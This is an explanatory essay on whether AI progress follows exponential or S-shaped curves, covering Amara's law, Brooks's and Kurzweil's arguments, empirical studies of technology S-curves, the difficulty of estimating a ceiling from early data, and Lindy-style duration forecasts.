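# S-curves, Amara's law and the dispute over exponential accounts of AI change

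## What does it mean to say that AI change is exponential, and what are the objections?

Forecasters of artificial intelligence often take a quantity that has grown fast, such as the length of task an AI system can complete, and extend its past growth into the future. People call this progress exponential because the past growth usually comes close to an exponential curve, and much of the argument about AI's future is over how far anyone can safely extend that curve. Some critics object that technologies tend to follow S-curves, which rise quickly and then level off. Others cite Amara's law, the futurist Roy Amara's saying that we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. These objections predict different things, although they often appear in the same article and a reader can easily mistake them for a single warning against hype. Both depend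 on what exactly the forecaster has plotted.

### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its rate of growth is proportional to its size. In symbols, y′ = ky, where y is the quantity, y′ its rate of change and k a constant. The solution is y = y₀e^(kt), where y₀ is the starting value and t is time. The quantity doubles every (ln 2)/k units of time, however large it is. It makes a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal steps up multiply the value by the same factor.

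Exponential growth need not be fast. People often use "exponential" for any sudden rise, a habit that Laboratorium's *Today's Usage Gripe* (2006) criticizes. A deposit earning 1% a year grows exponentially and takes about seventy years to double. Kucharski's *Exponentially counterintuitive* gives the rule of thumb that a quantity growing x% per period doubles in roughly 72/x periods. Even when each doubling is slow, the growth is surprising because ten doublings multiply the starting value by about a thousand.

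The logistic curve, the standard formula for an S-curve, adds one factor to the exponential equation: y′ = ky(1 − y/L), where L is the ceiling. While y is small next to L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where y is half of L. As y nears L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives an epidemic as the classic case, in which each patient infects others until hardly anyone remains to infect. The bracket is then the share of the population not yet infected. Hyperbolic growth departs from the exponential in the opposite direction, since its proportional rate rises with y and each doubling takes less time than the last.

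Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every period, while a second follows a logistic curve with the same starting value, the same growth constant k and a ceiling of 100.

| Period | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic falls short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 3% |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 7% |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 13% |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 | 24% |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 39% |
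| 7 | 128 | 56.4 | 56% |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 | 72% |

For three periods, the gap between the logistic and exponential curves stays below 7%, which ordinary measurement error could hide. By period 4, the logistic quantity has grown almost fourteenfold but is only 13% below the exponential. By period 8, the exponential is three and a half times as high as the logistic. At each point, the logistic curve's percentage shortfall is nearly equal to the percentage of the ceiling it has reached, so the ceiling is visible in the data only to the extent that the quantity has approached it.

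The logistic quantity's proportional growth slows from the start. It multiplies by 1.98 in the first period, 1.86 in the fourth and 1.28 in the eighth. Yet the amount it adds per period keeps rising until the seventh, from about 1 to about 17, so an observer who watched only absolute gains would see acceleration almost until the curve had passed half its ceiling. Raising the ceiling L from 100 to 1,000 moves the inflection point only from period 6.6 to about period 10, so a tenfold error in the ceiling shifts it by a little over three doubling times.

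### Capability, use and economic effect

"AI is growing exponentially" has no definite meaning until someone names the quantity that is growing. It may be capability (what AI systems can do), use (how many people and firms employ the systems, and how much), or economic effect (how this use changes output, jobs and prices). These have different units and limits, and they need not change at the same pace.

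In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan places AI in a sequence that runs from methods and capabilities to products, early adoption and finally adaptation, when people change what they do in response to the technology. In an example from a review on the law site Jotwell, building the next language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Restating the thesis on their site of the same name, Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor describe a long causal chain between gains in capability and effects on society. They maintain that the chain would stay long even if AI systems began to improve themselves.

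In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, estimates that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software typically takes twenty years or more to spread at scale, he writes, and a technology must be deployed continuously for over fifty years to reshape the economy. He thinks forecasters go wrong by switching between these time scales. His figures are rough estimates based on experience and on cases he chose himself (Linux, electrification, container shipping), not on a systematic count. When a reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks dismissed the idea as the usual belief that this time is different, and offered no measurements.

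Brooks's best case is the self-driving car. Brooks (2017) recounts that in 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself along 20 kilometres of public freeway at 90 kilometres an hour. Almost forty years later, by Brooks's account, the leading American operator, Waymo, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny number compared with all the cars in the city. For most of that time, a chart of what the best self-driving vehicle could do would have looked nothing like a chart of how many people rode in one.

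The inference also fails in the other direction. Brooks uses Facebook and Twitter to show that the number of people on a social network has to level off, because there are only so many people. But we can't tell from a flattening number of users whether the software has stopped improving. We also can't conclude that the economic effect has peaked, since firms may go on reorganising around a tool long after they have all bought it.

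### The case for extending the curve

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, made the exponential case in *Failing to understand the exponential, again* (2025). He began with the first weeks of Covid-19, when anyone who extended the case counts could see a pandemic coming, but most politicians and commentators still treated it as remote. He saw the same error in claims that AI progress has plateaued. People notice that AI still makes mistakes when it writes programs and conclude that it will never do the job properly. Or they chat with two successive models, find little difference, and decide that progress has ended, though neither observation measures the trend.

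Schrittwieser took the trend from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. METR had found that the time horizon was doubling about every seven months. Because METR's tasks come largely from software work, Schrittwieser also used GDPval, an OpenAI test built from tasks in 44 occupations, on which the best models were approaching human experts' level. He forecast that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, that at least one would match experts across many industries before the end of that year, and that models would often outperform experts by the end of 2027.

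This argument is more modest than critics of exponentials tend to assume. The leading models of the time had horizons of a little over two hours, so a horizon of a working day was about two doublings away. A person can accept that every exponential ends and still make that forecast, provided the ceiling is not close. The horizon did keep rising. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly three and a half months, and reports a further big jump at the start of 2026, though that measurement is unreliable.

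Another proponent, the blogger joelbkr, relies on the same kind of record in *Straight lines on graphs*, which holds that AI progress is remarkably regular as well as fast. He says people come to believe this after seeing the straight line predict progress better than they did, and that rational debate has little to do with it. The evidence is therefore past success at extrapolation, which doesn't explain why the line is straight or what would bend it.

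The Covid comparison is flawed here because epidemics are S-curves. Extrapolating case counts worked in early 2020 because the virus had reached so few people. Epidemiologists can also estimate the ceiling in advance from the number of people who can catch the disease, as Astral Codex Ten observes, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI. The comparison therefore supports forecasts a few doublings ahead but gives little support for longer ones.

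The second gap is between capability and use. Schrittwieser concluded from his two benchmarks that 2026 would be pivotal for the spread of AI through the economy, but both measure what models can do under test. METR's tasks differ from ordinary work in that all of them can be scored automatically and none requires dealing with other autonomous agents. METR lists these differences itself, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* repeats them. GDPval stays closer to real jobs, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) treats it as a good example of a fundamentally flawed approach, which is to use a benchmark to predict when work will be automated. These objections do not count against Schrittwieser's forecasts of capability, but his conclusion about the economy needs separate evidence.

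### Brooks's two objections

Brooks published the best-known statement of the opposing view on his blog in September 2017, and MIT Technology Review ran a shortened version the next month as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. Two of his seven sins, "exponentialism" and the misjudgement that Amara's law describes, are relevant here.

Brooks uses "exponentialism" to mean the assumption that a curve that has been exponential will stay exponential. In the longer version, Brooks gives three ways this assumption can fail. One is that the process may hit a physical limit, as Moore's law did. Engineers kept doubling the number of components on a chip for fifty years, at intervals that lengthened from one year to more than two, until the components held so few electrons that quantum effects interfered. Another is that demand may run out. Brooks's example is the $400 iPod, whose storage doubled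 every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the top iPhone that year had 256. Buyers could already carry their whole music collection, so they stopped asking for more storage.

The remaining possibility is that the process was never exponential, as Brooks argued about AI. Deep learning, the method behind the field's recent gains, had taken thirty years to mature. He called its success an isolated event and saw no law that determined when the next one would come. That was a reasonable view in 2017, when nobody had a long series of measurements to test it against. METR's series now weakens the objection, because a regular trend over several years suggests a steady underlying process, though it doesn't identify the process or its limit.

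*All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves* makes the levelling-off objection in a more general form. It argues that growth uses up whatever feeds it, and that long-run history looks exponential only because S-curves have stacked on top of one another. It also grants that humanity may be nowhere near the end of the stack. Astral Codex Ten accepts that every exponential ends but replies that this does not tell us when. The reply seems right as far as it goes. In the worked example, "there is a ceiling" is equally true at period 1 and at period 7, and telling the two apart requires an estimate of L. Without one, the objection does not count against a forecast two doublings ahead.

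Brooks illustrates Amara's law with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Its first satellites went up in 1978 so that the military could deliver munitions precisely. The programme was nearly cancelled repeatedly, and its first operational use came only in 1991. Today GPS helps to synchronise the electricity grid, guides aircraft and tracks runners' watches, none of which its designers had planned. Brooks thought that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s, in the 1980s and again in 2017, and that they were probably underestimating it in the long term. He did not claim that every technology follows this pattern. He blamed the delay on slow deployment. Factories still run on a type of controller that dates from 1968, and one large manufacturer told him that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

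In 2017 Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. By 2026 Redwood Research was describing AI systems that complete very large software projects if the results are easy to check. This rapid progress in capability weakens one half of Brooks's scepticism but not the other, his argument about factories.

Amara's law does not require growth to slow down. An essay in Inference compares two series that start at 1, one adding 10 at each step and the other doubling. After five steps the first is at 51 and the second at 32. After six they are at 61 and 64, and after ten at 101 and 1,024. Someone who expected steady additions from a quantity that was doubling would overestimate it for five steps and underestimate it from then on, so a pure exponential can produce the pattern Amara described. The levelling-off objection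 predicts that the long-run outcome will fall below the extended curve, whereas Amara's law predicts that it will exceed what people had come to believe after a disappointing start.

An S-curve and Amara's law can both describe one technology if they apply to different quantities. The GPS constellation has hardly grown, from 24 satellites to 31, while the uses of its signal kept multiplying for decades. AI capability could likewise flatten within a few years and still leave firms with a generation's work in applying what already exists. It could also keep doubling while its economic effect disappoints for a decade, because firms have not reorganized to use it.

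## Do technologies really improve along S-curves?

Anyone who claims that a technology's performance follows an S-curve has to explain what slows it down. Epidemics and social networks level off because they run out of new people to reach, but nothing so obvious runs out when engineers try to make a lamp more efficient or a chip denser.

Sometimes a physical limit causes the slowdown. A tungsten filament gives more light per watt the hotter it runs, but tungsten melts at about 3,400°C, so a filament bulb can never be very efficient. More often, progress slows well before any such limit because engineers make the easier improvements first and leave the harder ones for later. The parts of a mature design also depend on one another, so changing one means changing the rest. Performance may keep rising as long as someone funds the research, but each gain takes more research than the last, and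 eventually firms invest elsewhere.

Richard Foster, a director at the consultancy McKinsey, gave the idea its classic form in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He plotted a technology's performance against the effort firms had put into improving it. Early effort yields little while engineers are still learning what works. Gains then come quickly, until the technology nears its limit and even heavy spending produces almost no improvement. Foster advised managers to identify that limit and move to a successor technology before a rival did.

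Foster's horizontal axis shows effort, whereas forecasters usually plot performance against time, and the two charts can look different. Suppose that performance rises with the square root of cumulative effort, so that doubling performance takes four times the cumulative effort. If annual effort doubles every year, performance doubles every two years, and the chart against time shows an exponential. Once annual effort stops growing, each doubling takes four times as long as the one before, so the curve bends sharply even though the technology has no ceiling.

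Theodore Modis, a physicist turned business forecaster, claimed more broadly in *Predictions* (1992) that anything that grows by competing for a limited resource behaves like a species filling a niche. He fitted logistic curves to product sales and even to the running total of Mozart's compositions. Many of the fits look good, but a curve with three adjustable numbers will fit most series that rise and then stop. A good fit after the event is therefore weak evidence of what caused the levelling, and even weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted it.

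### Steps instead of curves

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, two marketing scholars, tested the S-curve in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005). They thought the existing support for it rested on scattered cases and some circular definitions. For instance, if a technology is only called new once the old one has levelled off, then every old technology will have levelled off by definition. Sood and Tellis took 14 technologies from four markets (lighting, computer memory, monitors and printers) and reconstructed each one's history from sources such as technical journals and company records. They measured performance on the attribute that mattered most to buyers, such as lumens per watt for lamps.

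Performance typically stayed flat for years, jumped, and went flat again, so the histories did not fit a single S-curve. Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lamps stagnated for almost twenty years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, until a large improvement put them back in front. A manager who mistook the flat stretch for the top of an S-curve would have abandoned the technology too early.

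The same scholars later worked with two statisticians to apply this finding in a comparison of forecasting models. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) used 804 yearly observations of 25 technologies from six markets. The researchers withheld the last five years of each series and tested how well several models predicted them. Their own model, Step And Wait, uses a technology's history and those of the other technologies to estimate how long its performance will stay flat and how large its next jump will be. The table gives the median error on a logarithmic scale, first for predictions from past performance alone and then for predictions that also used other information, such as the number of competing technologies.

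| Model | Assumed path | Past performance only | With added information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | Irregular steps | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | Flat | 0.24 | – |
| Gupta | Irregular steps | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Tobit II | Irregular steps | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Exponential | Constant proportional growth | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The most striking result is in the second row, where assuming no change for five years beat both the logistic and the exponential curve. The logistic did better than the exponential when the models had only past performance, and the two did almost equally well once they had the added information. One of the rival step models did badly, so allowing for jumps does not by itself explain why Step And Wait did best.

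These results are evidence against using smooth curves for short forecasts, but weaker evidence against the idea that technologies level off. Sood and colleagues recorded the best product on sale each year, and that record has to move in steps because firms release products at intervals, even if their laboratories improve steadily. The size and frequency of the steps vary by technology. By their estimates, filament bulbs took almost twenty years on average to gain about 12%, while magnetic memory gained about 40% every fifteen months, which looks smooth over a long period. They acknowledge that their data don't include research spending, so they tested performance against time and did not test Foster's claim about effort. The 2012 contest also isn't an independent check on the 2005 study, since Sood and Tellis worked on both.

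A plateau may also reflect firms' decisions. Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020), in *Choosing Technology*, ask why technologies should show regular S-curves at all if their development depends on entrepreneurs' choices. Clayton Christensen's *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), a study of disk drives, suggests part of an answer. Some manufacturers concluded that the established type of recording head was near its limit and switched to a new one. Others kept improving the old type well past the point at which their rivals had given up on it. The limit that the first group saw was partly a forecast, and by acting on it they ended their own progress with the old technology.

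### Moore's law and the choice of what to follow

Moore's law began in 1965, when Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the interval to two years. Chipmakers kept the trend going with a succession of techniques. They print circuits with light, and each time a wavelength could no longer produce finer lines, they looked for a shorter one or a way to print finer lines with the same one. In 2007 Intel replaced the material used for the insulating layer inside each transistor, because the layer had become so thin that current leaked through it. In 2011 it announced upright transistors because flat ones leaked too much. On a chart, the gains from any one of these techniques would level off, while the number of transistors per chip kept rising.

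Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs per second, did level off. It had risen for decades as transistors shrank, for a reason that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock speed. If every dimension and the voltage shrink by a factor of s, then C falls by s, V² falls by s², and f can rise by s. The power and area of each transistor therefore both fall by s², so the chip can run faster without getting hotter.

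By the mid-2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are switched off. With V fixed, the fall in C and the rise in f cancel out, so each transistor uses as much power as before in a smaller space. Heat per unit of area therefore rises by a factor of s², doubling with every generation of chips. In 2004 Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 and turned to chips with several processors side by side. The fastest desktop chips now reach about 6 gigahertz, less than double the 3.8 of the fastest Pentium 4. Over roughly the same twenty years, the number of transistors rose from 125 million on a Pentium 4 to 208 billion on Nvidia's Blackwell, though Blackwell is a different kind of product, an AI processor that joins two very large chips.

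Computing came close to leveling off for programs that must do one step after another, but not for work that can be split into many parallel pieces, including the training of AI systems. Brooks, who treated Moore's law as finished, could point to the lengthening intervals between doublings. Someone who tracks a different quantity, transistors per package, can say that it has merely slowed.

S-curves describe techniques better than functions, because a function can pass from one technique to the next. Turning electricity into light is a function, and the filament bulb is one technique for doing it. Sood and colleagues put the long-run improvement of filament bulbs at about 2% a year and that of LEDs at about 13%, so someone watching only filaments would have seen stagnation while lighting as a whole was improving. The same distinction applies to forecasts about AI. The claim that language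 models trained on ever more text will level off is about a technique, and it could be true while AI systems keep getting better by other means.

### Can successors keep arriving?

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil built his account of the future on such successions. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that a method grows exponentially until it exhausts its potential, then a new method takes over and growth continues. On the science website Edge, he described each method as an S-curve and argued that the pressure to find a replacement grows as the current method's limits become apparent. He counted five such methods in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 but computing to keep improving.

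Kurzweil's evidence was a chart of 49 well-known machines, showing how much computing speed $1,000 would buy. The doubling time fell from three years before 1950 to two years by the mid-1960s, and to one year by the time he wrote. This is faster than exponential growth, and he expected the acceleration to continue. The handovers did continue, but at a slower pace, at least on the nearest comparable measure. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022) puts the doubling time of performance per dollar for graphics processors, which now do most AI computing, at about two and a half years between 2006 and 2021.

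Sood and colleagues offer some support for acceleration, since technologies introduced later in their sample tend to improve faster. But the sample mixes old lighting technologies with recent digital ones, and the pattern weakens within a single market. A type of microwave-powered lamp introduced in 1989 improved by only about 1% a year, more slowly than the filament bulb of 1879. Among monitors, the cathode-ray tube of 1929 improved faster than the OLED screen of 1971. Sood and colleagues also found that Moore's law does not generalize across markets. Of their 25 technologies, only fibre optics and wireless came close to doubling every eighteen months.

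Whether successive S-curves add up to an exponential depends on how much higher each new ceiling is and how long it takes to arrive. If each technique can do ten times as much as the one before and a new one appears every decade, performance improves tenfold per decade. A forecaster can represent this by multiplying several S-curves together. If the next technique offers only a fivefold gain and the one after that a doubling, performance falls below the exponential trend even though a better technique arrived each time. A technique may also have no better successor, as happened with air speed records after the 1970s. Past successions are evidence that engineers have often found a successor in time, but they don't guarantee that engineers will find the next one.

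Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked Kurzweil's account in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which MIT Technology Review published in October 2011. The singularity is Kurzweil's name for a time, which he put at 2045, when machine intelligence improves so fast that it breaks with all earlier history. Allen and Greaves argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because human-level AI also needs the right software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists the routes they considered: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought brain research would run into a "complexity brake". In the passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that the more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find between neurons, so understanding it becomes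 harder as they learn more.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later with *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments of his later book. He also argued that the brain's design cannot be more complex than the genome that specifies it, which he estimated at about 50 million bytes after compression. To show that software improves too, he cited a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000.

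The genome argument is weak because the genome limits the length of the instructions for building a brain, not the time scientists will need to work out what those instructions do. The algorithm figure is better evidence against the claim that software must lag, though it comes from a single kind of problem. The route AI has taken since has damaged Allen and Greaves's case most. Developers trained big networks on data, with very little help from a detailed understanding of the brain, and got from the systems of 2011 to ones that complete large software projects. This undermines Allen and Greaves's choice of example but doesn't rule out a more general brake, in which each advance makes the next one harder to find.

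Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured a decline in research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They treated a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers working on it multiplied by the growth each one produces. To estimate the number of researchers behind Moore's law, they divided the chip industry's research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. Transistor density grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, doubling roughly every two years. Because that growth stayed steady while the estimated number of researchers rose eighteenfold, the growth each researcher produced fell by a factor of eighteen. At 2014 productivity, the number of researchers in 1971 would have raised density by only about 2% a year.

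Some of this research went into improvements other than density, such as lower power use, so the true fall in productivity may be smaller. Even so, on the study's figures, both sides of the 2011 exchange could have been partly right. Research became less productive throughout, but the exponential continued because the industry kept increasing its research effort. Kurzweil had allowed for this, since he expected a profitable technology to attract more resources. But those resources must themselves keep growing exponentially. The effort behind Moore's law had to double about every ten years, which is easier for a young industry than for one that already employs a large share of the qualified people.

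Modis objected instead that the chain is itself an S-curve. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he assembled 28 milestones running from the Big Bang to the internet and fitted a logistic curve to them. The fit put the present near the inflection point, so he expected later milestones to arrive at longer and longer intervals. Kurzweil used the same milestones as evidence of acceleration. The list can't settle the matter, partly because people remember recent events better and so find more milestones among them. Logistic fits are also unreliable here. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) reports that S-curves fitted to incomplete data typically place the inflection point close to the present, wherever it really lies. Modis's fit would therefore be likely to put it there even if the true turning point were centuries away.

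Modis was still right that no physical quantity can grow exponentially for ever, so "all exponentials become S-curves" establishes that a ceiling exists, but not how high it is or when it will be reached. For some functions, such as lighting, physics sets the height. No lamp can give more than 683 lumens per watt, and the limit for white light is lower. The best LED lamps on sale already give about 200, so lamp efficiency cannot double twice more, even if another technique replaces LEDs.

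## Can early data show when a curve will level off?

In the earlier example of a quantity that doubles every period towards a ceiling of 100, the logistic curve had fallen 7% below the exponential after three periods. An observer who knew the growth constant k in advance could detect that gap with careful measurements. Most forecasters have to estimate k from the same few points, and then the gap almost vanishes. An exponential that starts at 1.01 and grows by 95.5% per period, instead of 100%, passes within about 1% of the logistic curve at periods 0, 1, 2 and 3. By period 8, this exponential has reached about 215 and the logistic curve 72.

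*Sigmoids behaving badly*, by Sandberg and colleagues, gives a general model of growth, y′ = kyH(y), where H is a damping function that starts at 1 when y is tiny and falls to 0 at the ceiling L. For the logistic curve H is 1 − y/L, and other choices of H give S-curves of other shapes. While H stays close to 1, an observer can estimate k from the data but learns almost nothing about L or when the inflection point will come. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author, had made the same point in an earlier post, *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*. He wrote that the forecaster's real task is to estimate the strength of a damping term that may be invisible in the initial data.

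In one of their examples, early data give no sign of the ceiling. They set H = min(1, 2 − 2y/L), the smaller of the two values. Below half the ceiling, the second value is greater than 1, so H is 1 and growth is exactly exponential. Above half the ceiling, H falls in a straight line to zero. Two quantities with the same k and the same starting value, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of a million, follow identical paths until they reach 50, so nobody could tell them apart even with perfect data from below that level. The first quantity then slows quickly, reaching 80% of its ceiling one doubling time after the slowdown begins and 94% after two.

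Modellers of biological growth face the same limit. In *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022), 22 simulated observations from the first five days of growth were enough to estimate the growth rate but not the ceiling. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports that early and middle data together determine a logistic ceiling in principle, but with an extremely wide confidence region. Even for epidemics, whose mechanism scientists understand well, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Predictability* that nobody can calculate the turning point with certainty before it arrives.

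Sandberg and colleagues also simulated the forecaster's task 500 times. Each time, they generated five noisy points from before the inflection of a curve with a true ceiling of 1, then estimated the ceiling from those points. The average estimate was 0.88 when they also estimated k, and 1.04 when they used the true k.

Those averages make the method look more accurate than it is. Before using any data, it treated every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, so a forecaster who ignored the data and always guessed the midpoint, 1, would have been exactly right. The averages also don't show how much the estimates varied. An estimate from a single run is far less certain than the average of 500, and a forecaster of a real technology gets only one run. People forecasting AI also don't know in advance that the ceiling lies within a narrow range.

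### Why fitted curves tend to bend at the present

The errors also tend to place the inflection point near the present, as with Modis's list of cosmic milestones. For a logistic curve, that means a predicted ceiling of about twice the current level. One likely reason is that steady acceleration rules out a past inflection but hardly limits how far ahead it could be, so a few low readings at the end of the data are enough to move the estimate close to the present. Someone who refits the curve each year may therefore keep predicting that a plateau is near, at a higher level each time.

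Marketing researchers independently found a similar pattern. They often use the Bass model, in which some people adopt a product on their own initiative and others imitate earlier adopters. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) note that ceilings estimated from the data are often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last period observed. These estimates may sometimes be correct, because the market really was full. But the estimated strength of imitation also tends to fall as researchers add later observations. If the early estimates were sound, later data should raise them about as often as lower them.

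Whether a forecaster overestimates or underestimates the ceiling depends on how the damping works. Suppose the true ceiling is 100, and the forecaster knows k and can measure the current growth rate exactly. The forecaster assumes logistic damping and calculates the ceiling from the slowdown so far. The table gives the result for three kinds of true damping.

| Level reached | Damping starts early, H = 1 − √(y/L) | Logistic, H = 1 − y/L | Damping starts late, H = 1 − (y/L)² |
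|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 25 | 50 | 100 | 400 |
| 50 | 71 | 100 | 200 |

If growth starts to slow early but does so gradually, a forecaster is likely to put the ceiling too low, so Sandberg and colleagues advise treating an early estimate as a lower bound in this case. If growth slows late and abruptly, the forecaster sees almost no slowdown in the early data and puts the ceiling much too high. Nobody knows which of these patterns describes AI.

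The forecast therefore depends partly on the formula chosen for the curve. The Gompertz curve, another popular S-curve, inflects at about 37% of its ceiling instead of the logistic's 50%. If a quantity now at 10 were known to be exactly at its inflection, the logistic would put its ceiling at 20 and the Gompertz at about 27. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 growth models and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection comes. In tests on simulated data, they found it easier to identify a class of suitable models than to pick out the best model. Combined forecasts tended to do better than individual ones. Averaging forecasts from several formulas gives some protection against a badly chosen one, but the ceilings in all of them still have to be estimated from the same data.

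Fitting a curve to early data can't prove that growth will continue any more than it can prove a plateau, even after ten doublings of exponential growth. In the example with H = min(1, 2 − 2y/L), the data below 50 fit a ceiling of 100, a ceiling of a million and no ceiling at all equally well. A good exponential fit rules out only ceilings that would already have slowed growth measurably. If the damping is logistic, k is known and measurements are accurate to 10%, then seeing no slowdown means the ceiling is at least ten times the current level, which leaves room for about three more doublings. If damping starts only at half the ceiling, the same data are compatible with a slowdown that begins tomorrow.

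### A default for trends that nobody understands

For lamps, the ceiling can be calculated from physics, though not from performance data. In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposed a default for cases where forecasters have no such knowledge. He argued that, in true ignorance, people should expect a process to continue for about as long as it already has, a rule known as Lindy's law. He dated the current era of AI progress from 2019, so by this rule the trend should last about another seven years. He put the chance that it would last less than another two years at 22%.

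The figure follows from an argument that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in *Nature* in 1993. Suppose the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life. A seven-year-old trend will end within two more years only if its whole life is shorter than nine years, which means that more than 7/9 of it is already over. The chance of that is 1 − 7/9, or about 22%. By the same reasoning, the chance that the trend lasts longer than t years in total is 7/t. This chance is 1/2 for fourteen years, which is where "another seven years" comes from, and 1/3 for twenty-one.

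These odds cover a very wide range of times. Gott usually gave a 95% interval for the time a thing has left, from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times that age. For a seven-year-old trend, that is about nine weeks to 273 years.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) explains how similar odds can arise without assuming that the present is a random moment. Suppose that the trend has the same chance of breaking every year and that, at the outset, every value of that chance is equally likely. Seven unbroken years make the high values implausible. A rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1814 then gives a 1 in 9 chance that the trend breaks in the next year and, if it survives, a 1 in 10 chance that it breaks in the year after. The chance of a break within two years is therefore 20%, close to Alexander's figure. On this account, the trend's survival changes the observer's estimate of how sturdy it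 is without making it any sturdier.

Alexander says both that a trend lasts as long again "on average" and that this is the median prediction, but Ord shows that these cannot both be true. The 22% comes from the median version of the rule, under which the average remaining life is infinite, because a small chance of an enormously long life dominates the average. For the average remaining life to equal the present age, the chance of lasting beyond t years has to be (7/t)², and the chance of ending within two years rises to 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%.

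The starting date matters about as much. Alexander concedes that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary and mentions 2017 as an alternative. Others might choose 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, or 2024, if they think the pace changed then.

| Trend dated from | Age in 2026 | Ends within two years, median version | Ends within two years, average version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 years | 13% | 23% |
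| 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

Even if the starting date were certain, it would be unclear what counts as an ending. Alexander describes the rule as a prediction of when a trend will change shape, and a trend can change shape by speeding up. The 22% therefore includes some chance of acceleration, so the chance of levelling off within two years must be lower, but the rule gives no way to separate the two.

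Caves (2008) makes a more basic objection in *Predicting future duration from present age*. He accepts Gott's reasoning when the observer does not know something's age. But he argues that an observer who learns the age should start with their prior beliefs about how long such things last, rule out total durations shorter than that age, and rescale the remaining probabilities. This reproduces Gott's rule only if the prior probability of a total duration T is proportional to 1/T², a prior that suits someone who can identify no natural time scale for the process. Gott's rule therefore depends on a choice of prior and does not follow automatically from ignorance.

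To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department in 1999. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living to twice its current age. Caves picked the six that were over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live that long, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the list. By 2008 all six had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

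Gott predicted how much longer the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared would stay open. Ord reports that all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within the 95% interval. But that interval runs from 1/39 of a play's age to 39 times its age, so a play is unlikely to close outside it. The plays were also chosen without regard to age, and Caves agrees that the rule works for such samples. Ord adds that a rule can be right on balance and still give poor individual estimates. If someone applied this one to every person in every year of their life, half the estimates would be too high and half too low, and many would be absurd.

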